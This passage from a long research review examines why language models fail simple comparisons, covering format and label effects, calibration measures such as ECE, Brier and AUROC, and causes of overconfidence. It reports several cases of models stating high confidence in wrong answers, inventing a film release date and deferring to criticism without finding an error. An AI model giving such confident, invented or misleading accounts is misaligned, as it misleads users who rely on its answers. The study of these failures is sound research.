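| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

The best models have almost stopped making the original error. They now more often make the reverse one, choosing the less convenient option when nothing requires it. The people who checked the scenarios made this reverse error in about 10% of their ratings. GPT-5.4 still missed the requirement more than half the time when an object had to be present, but almost never missed other kinds of requirement, such as an unmet precondition or a service that a shop doesn't offer.

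### Whether picking the procedure is part of reasoning

Saying that a model took a shortcut doesn't excuse its failure of reasoning, because someone who knows two methods and uses the wrong one has still reasoned badly. This objection is especially strong for the car-wash question. The only reasoning the question requires is noticing that the car must be at the car wash, so a model that fails to notice this has done none of the required reasoning. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present to be washed and merely fail to activate that knowledge, but activating the right knowledge is a large part of what people mean by common sense.

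The steps are easier to separate in questions about rivers and mountains. A model has to recall two numbers, compare them and rely on the result. Lehmann and colleagues show that many models can produce usable numbers when asked, and comparing plain numbers is usually easy for them. The models fail to rely on the result, so it's fair to call this a different fault from having no method.

Defenders of the view can add that a shortcut is easier to fix than a missing procedure, which the model would have to learn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never answering the car-wash question correctly to answering it correctly 85% of the time after it was given a few lines of instruction that didn't mention cars. For several GPT models, switching on thinking was enough.

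The evidence supports the first half of this defence better than the second. The successful prompt was tested on one question, and its scheme failed inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use. Reasoning before the answer is a more general remedy, but its effect varies. It removed nearly all influence of the surface cues in the larger Qwen3 models. Yet Tang found that extended thinking added only about 3 points across 20 kinds of trick question and worsened results on some of them.

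A full fix would also have to let the model keep using the cue on questions where it gives the right answer. For example, walking is the sensible way to cover 50 metres to a car wash when the errand is to buy a gift card there. In 88 of the 100 pairs by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually chose correctly on each of the two versions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81 pairs and GPT-5.4 in 63.

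## Whether the format or the answer labels cause the failure

Some of the failures described so far may be caused by the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost points on Irish grammar because it wrote explanations, and the scorer, which accepted only a letter, missed its answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one prompt layout but named the wrong number in another. Although these failures differ, both would appear in a table of scores as a drop in accuracy.

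### How much of a score the test can produce

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case against the tests. They gave seven instruction-tuned models six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates that differed only in wording and layout. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored Google's Gemma 2 9B by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options. Its accuracy ranged from 25%, about chance, to 90%, depending on the template.

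They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones. Gemma now averaged 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to about half a point. (The paper reports a remaining gap of 17 points between the best and worst templates, but 12 scores with a standard deviation that small can differ by at most about 2.5 points, so 1.7 is more likely.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally steady results, so a judge model isn't essential.

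But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Human annotators checked the replies to 300 of the questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of these questions, the reply was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models ran without random sampling, so the template must have made the difference. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that format matters little for a model's overall score, but a claim that a model fails on a particular comparison may be true only for some templates.

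Labels can affect scores even more than templates do. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models four-option exam questions and told them to reply with only the label. The models averaged 63% with the labels 1 to 4, 42% with A to D and 33% with Roman numerals. A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label.

Most of this gap seems to come from replies that used no permitted label. On a harder set of questions, 99% of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers, 51% when they were letters and 44% when they were Roman numerals. Many models answered with a number when told to use a letter. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39% with numbers and 8% with letters, but only 15% of its replies used a permitted label when the labels were letters. OLMo-2 32B, which nearly always used a permitted label, scored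 between 42% and 45% with all three kinds of label.

Lim and Lim also removed the text of the options and left only the labels, so any permitted reply had about a 25% chance of being right. The models averaged 23% with numbers but only 14% with letters and 13% with Roman numerals, although there was nothing to reason about. Lim and Lim call this a fundamental failure to follow simple instructions, which is fair for these models. But they were open models compressed to run on one graphics card, and the results show little about whether they knew the answers.

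### Five checks

Testers can use five checks to find out whether the format causes a failure. If the failure persists after a check, the explanation in the middle column becomes unlikely.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two inputs | A preference for the input in one position | A preference for an answer such as "equivalent", which stays right or wrong after the swap |
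| Rename the labels | A preference for a particular word, letter or number | Trouble with the new labels, or a preference for accepting or rejecting |
| Allow free text | Answers lost to a rigid format | Mistakes in reading the text |
| Ask the opposite question | A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" | Confusion caused by questions that aren't exact opposites |
| Ask a control question that needs the same parts | A missing fact or skill | Failure to combine the parts |

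Most models passed the control questions for the Alice puzzle and still failed the puzzle, which shows the limit of control questions. Free text has a different drawback, because it often gives the model more room to reason. A better score may then come from the extra reasoning rather than the looser format.

All five checks also need a baseline, because a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared eight models' answers to 40 statements. The answers differed in 7.0% of pairs with equivalent wordings and in 4.2% of pairs with identical prompts. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore variation between runs. The remaining difference might not hold for models in general, because the study tested only eight.

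Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows why one check is rarely enough. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose between two courses of action in moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the study measures bias rather than accuracy. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let d be the share of replies favouring the course when "yes" stands for it, minus the share when "no" does. A consistent respondent has a d of 0. Measuring d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first separates two effects:

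word effect = ½(d_yes-first + d_no-first)

position effect = ½(d_yes-first − d_no-first)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, d was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published effects imply −0.49 with "no" first. The word effect is therefore −0.70, a strong bias towards "no", and the position effect is −0.21, a weaker bias towards the second option. Swapping the order of the options would have revealed only the position effect. With thinking on, d was about 0.7 closer to zero.

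GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased, with a d of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter meant which. Luna showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it, and this persisted with other labels such as numbers and symbols. In the original format, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled out a bias towards affirming. The unfamiliar labels may also have created some of the affirmative bias.

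When the models could state their decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to one course, and two judge models never disagreed about which one. These decisions also agreed closely with ratings that Huang had collected separately on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). The models evidently had fairly stable views, and the answer labels distorted them.

### Questions with "not"

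Asking the opposite question is the easiest check to get wrong, because "yes" and "no" are ambiguous as answers to a negative question. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. In one condition, the model had to write a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". A fixed rule scored the first word, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted.

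The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Stronger judge models reviewed the conflicts after negative questions and agreed with the sentence 93% to 96% of the time. The sentences also closely matched the same models' free-form answers, so the models' judgements stayed the same and only their use of "yes" changed.

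The scorer used the rule that "yes" to "Do you not agree?" means "I agree". The models followed this rule in 99% of English replies to "Don't you think...?" but in only 22% of replies to questions such as "Do you not agree...?" When the question negated an adjective, as in "Wasn't it wrong?", they followed it in 97% of English replies but only 21% of Chinese ones. A scorer that applied one rule to both languages would often record the same judgement as approval in one and disapproval in the other.

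Plain questions produced a smaller bias. The models leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, they judged an act wrong about 22 percentage points less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. Four of five models didn't favour the word "no" on Braun's English questions about legal texts, so this bias may depend on the subject. The models also tended to choose the option containing the word used in the question, and reversing the order of the options didn't remove that preference.

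Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used opposite questions to test whether 29 models could tell what follows from a sentence. If Savir is probably going to be at a party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he will certainly be there. The questions came in forms such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" For each model, Hasan and colleagues reported the lower of two accuracies:

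floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that most of the models answer from a fixed bias rather than from the logic.

The wording of the opposite questions explains part of this result. "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can sound like a request for agreement. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of those containing "not correct" or "not valid". If it took the "not" questions as requests for agreement, about 82% of its answers to them were right, and it judged the inferences about as well as it did in the "incorrect" and "invalid" questions.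 The main test included a similar form, "Does it not follow that...?", on which the models averaged 29%.

The scoring has a more serious problem. A conclusion that doesn't follow may still be true. If we know only that Savir *might* be at the party, we can't tell whether he probably will be. A careful respondent could therefore answer "no" both to "Is it true that he probably will be?" and to "Is it false that he probably will be?", but the test counts the second "no" as an error. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" avoids the problem, because the correct answer is clearly "yes". On questions about whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

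The bias in many weaker models is harder to explain away. On the simpler questions, which contain no negation, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions and 97% of the invalid ones, and 19 of the 29 models still failed to beat chance on either the valid or the invalid inferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat chance on both, but accepted 35% of the invalid conclusions.

Some of those acceptances may be reasonable. Given that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, Sonnet often concluded that he will probably do both. That doesn't follow from the probabilities alone, but people who give a presentation at an event normally attend it. Hasan and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever they could and scored only the first word, so their results don't show how many errors would remain in free-text answers.

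### Contextual calibration

If testers can see a model's probabilities, they can try to correct a bias as well as detect it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a method called contextual calibration for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The tester first replaces the content of the question with something empty, such as "N/A". Since there is nothing to judge, any preference for one answer should come from the prompt and the labels. The tester then divides the probability of each answer to a real question by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to add up to one:

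q(y) = [p(y | question) / p(y | N/A)] / Σₖ [p(k | question) / p(k | N/A)]

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 on an empty question, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real one. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for "yes" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for "no". After rescaling, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes to "no" because the model favored "yes" less on the real question than on the empty one.

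*Calibrate Before Use* reports that the method raised GPT-3's accuracy on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt, and from 79.1% to 84.3% with eight.

Taking logarithms shows what the method can and can't repair:

ln[q(yes) / q(no)] = ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44

Calibration subtracts the same 0.85 from every question's score. This moves the criterion but leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the questions keep their order from most to least "yes". Calibration can therefore correct over-prediction in a model that gives higher probabilities of "yes" to the pairs for which "yes" is right, but it can't help much if the model barely distinguishes the pairs. For example, even a perfect correction would leave CodeLlama-13B at about 52% on programs in different languages.

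*Batch Calibration* (2023) points out a further difficulty with comparison questions. If the tester replaces both texts with "N/A", the two texts are identical, so "same" or "follows" is a sensible answer rather than a sign of bias. Suppose an unbiased model gives "same" a probability of 0.9 for this "N/A" pair and 0.8 for a real pair that matches. Calibration lowers the probability of "same" for the real pair to 0.31, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

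*Batch Calibration* instead estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of real questions. This avoids the false match but works best when the batch has a balanced mix of answers. If most pairs really are equivalent, a high average for "equivalent" partly reflects the correct answers rather than bias. Neither method helps much when a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer word by then.

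### Repairing the decimal error in Llama

Sandoval's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the most direct evidence that layout can cause a failed comparison. The question was always "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" Llama correctly answered 9.8 when "Answer:" followed the question. It answered 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, and usually or always did so in its official chat template. The model wrote out its answer, so the error can't be the result of a scorer looking for the wrong label.

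Sandoval traced the difference to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Llama has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that do this in parallel. Sandoval ran the model on the plain prompt and saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10. He then ran it on the question-and-answer prompt, replaced those heads' output with the saved output and let the remaining layers run. The model answered 9.8. When he did the reverse, putting the output from the question-and-answer prompt into the plain prompt's run, the model answered 9.11.

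The repair worked only at layer 10. Transplanting a whole layer's output, rather than just its attention output, produced gibberish. Within layer 10, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough, but seven were too few. The odd-numbered heads had no effect. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers. That is a broad claim to base on one question, and he leaves open whether the pattern exists in other models.

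The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful repairs out of 1,000, but he ran the model at temperature 0, without random sampling. Repeating the same prompt should give the same answer, so the 1,000 runs provide little more information than one. The paper also describes the repair as successful in 80% of the number pairs, but three of the five pairs needed no repair, and the repair failed on one of the other two.

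The paper also has inconsistencies. It gives the error rate for the chat template as both 95% and 100%, and an appendix lists the failing question-and-answer prompt as the one that works. For other models, it reports error rates such as 95% from ten runs, which is impossible unless some runs counted as half an error.

Even if the repair is reliable, the transplant may either restore the model's ability to compare the numbers or simply carry over the answer from the successful run. Researchers could distinguish these by taking the attention output from a plain prompt that lists 9.11 first and 9.8 second. If the model still answered 9.8 to the original question, the transplant would not just be carrying over "the first number is larger". In either case, the method needs a prompt that already works, so it is more useful for studying the error than for fixing it in practice.

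### What survives the checks

No study has applied all five checks to every failure, but the available evidence separates some of them fairly well:

| Failure | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on "Is it not correct that...?" | Mostly disappears if the question is a request for agreement |
| Llama-2 and Mistral naming the second number | The preference disappears when the examples alternate, but close numbers remain near chance |
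| Llama-3.1 on 9.8 and 9.11 | Disappears in one layout, but is a real error in the others |
| o3-mini on CUDA programs | Mostly survives, since removing the lean would add only about five points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on the river and the salt flat | Survives opposite questions and free text |
| The models of 2024 on the Alice puzzle | Survives free text and control questions |

Claude Opus 5's errors on overloaded beams don't fit neatly into the table. Even when it called a design impossible but labelled it "solved", the wrong label was only part of the error, because it had also given results for a beam that couldn't carry its load.

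The format clearly excuses a model when the scorer misses a correct answer or when a competent reader could interpret the question differently. A model that answers with a number when the prompt asked for a letter has made a real mistake in following instructions. That mistake can break software that expects a letter, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model can compare two things.

Neither the format nor the answer labels explain Llama's decimal error. Changing "Answer:" to "A:" does not suggest that 9.11 is larger, and the wrong answer was clear. The chat template is also the fairest setting for judging an instruction-tuned model because, as Chan and colleagues point out, training teaches the model to give successful responses in that format.

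This dependence on format is itself a reasoning fault, because the answer to a clear question should depend on its content. It makes the model less reliable but doesn't prove that the model can't compare decimals. How much it matters depends on which formats trigger it, and for Llama these included the one its developers made for ordinary chat.

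## What a model's confidence reveals

The 9.11 answer became well known partly because ChatGPT's wording was so confident. Responses that claimed to list every valid timetable were also worded confidently, as were the persuasive explanations for wrong answers to the Alice puzzle. People often hesitate when they suspect a mistake, but whether a model's lack of hesitation means it can't detect its own mistakes depends on how its confidence relates to its errors over many answers.

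### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) usually measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, though Guan and colleagues used it to compare confidence with recall. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 95% confidence, and 60 are right, the answers form a single confidence group and the ECE is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points.

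ECE doesn't show whether the model was less sure of the 40 answers it got wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two further measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

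AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence gives no help in finding the errors, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Here are three invented models that each get 60 of 100 answers right:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
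|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 35 points | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% | 90% | 33 points | 0.33 | 1 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. Model C is almost as overconfident as Model A, yet someone who knew how its confidence differed between right and wrong answers could pick out every wrong one. AUROC is therefore the most useful of the three measures for judging whether a model can detect its own mistakes. Model C's ECE would be 39 points if testers put 90% and 95% in separate groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this dependence on grouping as a weakness of ECE.

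Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

The result also depends on which kind of confidence testers measure. Suppose Model A answers a question about two rivers with "Certainly! It's the Danube", gives "Danube" a probability of 0.62 and states 95% confidence when asked. If it is right on 60% of such questions, its token probabilities are nearly calibrated, but its stated confidence is 35 points too high. Readers have to guess what probability its tone implies.

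Real models' stated confidence can also disagree with their token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exams. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5, and it stayed above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers. When a model was wrong, it had often spread its probability over several options. The token probabilities evidently contained information about the models' errors that was missing from the stated percentages.

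When a model reports high confidence in nearly every answer, that confidence is almost no help in identifying the right ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or above on 232 of 237 questions. It answered 71% of those correctly, compared with 70% of all the questions, so a high rating made a right answer barely more likely. Four of the five answers with lower ratings were wrong, so a lower rating was a good warning, though GPT-4o rarely gave one.

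### How training may produce overconfidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided early evidence that training affects calibration. OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

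Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model might be calibrated although nobody trains it to be. Suppose it gives an answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve its predictions of text, so training should remove the error, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give that answer. To test this, they sampled many responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, so it is hard for the model to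 predict.

Later studies disagree somewhat about which stage of post-training harms calibration and how serious the harm is. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributed the harm to instruction tuning and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning, added little. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. With two possible answers, this change turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. Raising the temperature keeps the questions in the same order from most to least certain, so this model resembled Model C more than Model A.

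To separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave exam questions in 57 subjects to the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 6 points for the base models, 19 for the tuned models without the template and 22 with it. ECE rose from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B. Some of this increase seems avoidable. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty in each correct token, reduced the error with little loss of accuracy.

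One proposed cause is the way tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. A model that developers tune to do well on them learns to answer whatever its chances. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

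p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.)

Guessing scores especially well on comparison questions, because they usually have only two possible answers. A model that knows nothing about the two inputs would gain half a point on average by guessing under the usual scoring, but would lose a point on average with t at 0.75. The incentive to guess could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented a release date for an Indian film instead of admitting that it didn't know it. It doesn't explain why a model would add "Certainly" or state 95% confidence, since it could guess and still admit doubt.

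Preference tuning may account for that part. Developers often use a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Training on those scores would directly affect tone and stated confidence.

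Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that instruction tuning also narrows the range of answers a model gives. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they asked it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it gave the correct probabilities when asked to describe the distribution.

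Jang and colleagues measured the mismatch by total variation distance, where pᵢ is the intended share of answer i and qᵢ is its actual share:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Always choosing A in the 70/30 task gives a distance of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.20 for the base version and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one. OLMo 2's developers release the model at every stage of training, and its average distance rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Training Qwen further on computer code, without instructions, didn't increase the distance, so extra training alone isn't the cause.

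If the same narrowing affects comparisons, a model that only slightly favours "equivalent" might give that answer every time, and ten identical replies would make it look certain. Repeating the most likely answer is sensible when a question has one right answer, and it needn't lower accuracy, but users could no longer detect the model's uncertainty by asking twice. This link to overconfidence is still an inference, because Jang and colleagues tested requests for random answers and simulated opinion surveys, not factual questions.

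### Estimates before and after a test

If a model could monitor its own work, we might expect it to estimate its score more accurately after a test than before. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested for this improvement in people and four chatbots. Two of their five studies used comparison questions. One had 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 Major League season (69 did). The other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. They chose facts that were hard or impossible to look up.

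In each study, 110 people took the test once and each chatbot took it 100 times. After a few practice questions with feedback, they estimated how many they would get right. They then answered the rest without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. The averages were as follows:

| | Trivia (of 22): before | Right | After | University (of 30): before | Right | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
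| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Guessing would give 11 and 15. ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed, and Gemini's became less accurate both times. In another of the studies, Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10 out of 20 sketches. It recognised an average of 0.9, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4.

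Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both comparison studies, and Claude Sonnet's did on the trivia questions, where its first estimates had been too low. People's estimates didn't improve on the trivia questions. They began close to the truth and ended below what guessing would achieve. These results are more mixed than the account in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, which reports that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations.

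Without feedback, the only way to improve an estimate was to notice how hard the questions had been. ChatGPT and Gemini showed no sign of using that information. The study tested four free chatbots from early 2025, and 100 runs of one model on the same questions vary much less than 100 people do, so the results are better evidence about those four products than about language models in general.

### Debates that both sides expect to win

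Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured overconfidence without deciding who was right. Only one side can win a debate, so the win probabilities of calibrated debaters must average 50%. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The average bet rose from 72.9 to 77.7 and then to 83.3.

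Both sides ended at 75 or higher in 61.7% of the debates. Each model bet before it saw its opponent's speech for that round, so the two had different information and could both reasonably have expected to win a particular debate. Prasad and Nguyen are therefore not quite right to call this result logically impossible. But different information can't raise average confidence over many debates above 50%, so the average is better evidence of overconfidence.

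Weaker opponents don't explain the models' overconfidence either. When models debated copies of themselves and knew their opponent was equally capable, their average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 during the debate. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average bet started at 50.0 but rose to 57.1.

The bets may not be pure estimates of probability, because the prompt told the models to think of them as amounts of money. Someone who sees a 60% chance of winning might reasonably stake everything at even odds. Still, models told they had a 50% chance of winning initially bet 50 on average, which suggests they treated the bet as a probability. By the last round, the conversation also contained three speeches by the model arguing for its own side. A model that continues text may well bet more after those speeches, however strong the opposing case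 is.

### Whether a confident error shows that a model can't check itself

A confident wrong comparison could mean that the model can't detect its error, or only that its tone carries little information about whether it is right. A single example can't settle this, because even a calibrated model is wrong, on average, in one of 20 answers it gives with 95% confidence. Users also share the errors and ignore the confident right answers, which would make any model look overconfident.

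If a model can detect its errors, its confidence should be lower on the items it gets wrong. Token probabilities often show this pattern, as they did on the medical questions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports the same pattern on a kind of comparison question, in which models had to choose between two abstracts. The more strongly a model's probabilities favoured one abstract, the more often it was right.

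Stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the trivia comparisons by Cash and colleagues, the chatbots' AUROC ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet, and on the university questions none was above 0.58. People scored 0.50 and 0.52 on the same two sets, so these questions may have given nobody much basis for doubt. On the sketches, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.74, close to people's 0.79, although it vastly overestimated its score. Its AUROC is imprecise because it got so few sketches right, but it shows that a very overconfident model can still be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

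*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that a model's confidence should be judged by what the model reports, not by what an outside observer infers from its probabilities. This standard is fair for a chat assistant, whose users see only the text. But it's too strict for deciding whether a model has the information to catch an error, because a model could have that information and report it badly.

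Another test is to ask the model to check its answer. The results are easy to misread when there are only two possible answers, because any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and, when asked "Are you sure?", changes 30% of its answers at random. On average, it will correct 6 errors, which looks like checking, but it will also change 24 right answers to wrong ones. Testers therefore need to know how often it changes right answers as well as wrong ones.

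The question can also pressure the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). A model that changes its answer when a user doubts it may be deferring without having found a mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) surveys the research on self-correction and concludes that asking a model to fix its work in the same conversation is unreliable and sometimes harmful.

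Models reported less confidence in an answer when it seemed to come from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options to an exam question either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they measured it, and 8 to 22 points higher in a smaller test of GPT-5.2. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were the user's. Some of the difference may come from wording, since at least one version of the question used "your answer" for the model's own answers and "the answer" for the user's.

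*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it appeared in someone else's text. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Adding a word that typically introduces a correction, such as "But" or "However", reduced it, and the most effective word cut it by 89.3%. The models could usually find the error but didn't check for it without such a cue. These were open models without reasoning training, and reasoning models write such words far more often.

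Asking about confidence separately from the answer can also help. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models how confident they were about a question before asking them to answer it. This significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence follow difficulty more closely.

Most of this evidence favours the weaker conclusion, that a confident tone is little indication of whether a model could find its mistake. The comparison failures differ in this respect. Claude Opus 5 could clearly check its beams and disks, since it rejected every impossible one when asked only about feasibility. Rechecking hardly helped the models that had listed too few timetables. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed to look up a release date to check its film answer.

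A fair test for decimals would show a model a few hundred of its own answers, right and wrong, each in a new conversation and presented as another person's work, with a neutral request to judge it. If the model rejected 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, its sensitivity (d′) would be about 2.1, which would mean it could check answers well even though its original confidence didn't show this. If it rejected 30% of both, d′ would be 0, and it would have shown no ability to check answers even when they weren't presented as its own.

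## How people do on the same questions

People also get simple questions wrong. About 20% of them think that 400 is more even than 798, according to *Language models and psychological sciences*, and 28.5% of the people in Wunderlich's car-wash poll chose to walk. Yet reports of model failures often assume that people would have answered correctly. For example, *Number Cookbook* (2024), a test of how models handle numbers, describes its tasks as typically easy for people and counts mistakes on 8/7 + 3/5 among models' surprising errors.

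Nobody concludes from such answers that these people can't reason. If a wrong answer doesn't show that a person can't reason, the same answer can't by itself show that a model can't. But people do many other things that show they can reason, and a model needs supporting evidence of its own. The right standard also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who relies on an assistant needs correct answers however badly people do, while a psychologist who uses a model to study human thinking may learn as much from its errors as from its correct answers.

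### A dispute over 80 sentences

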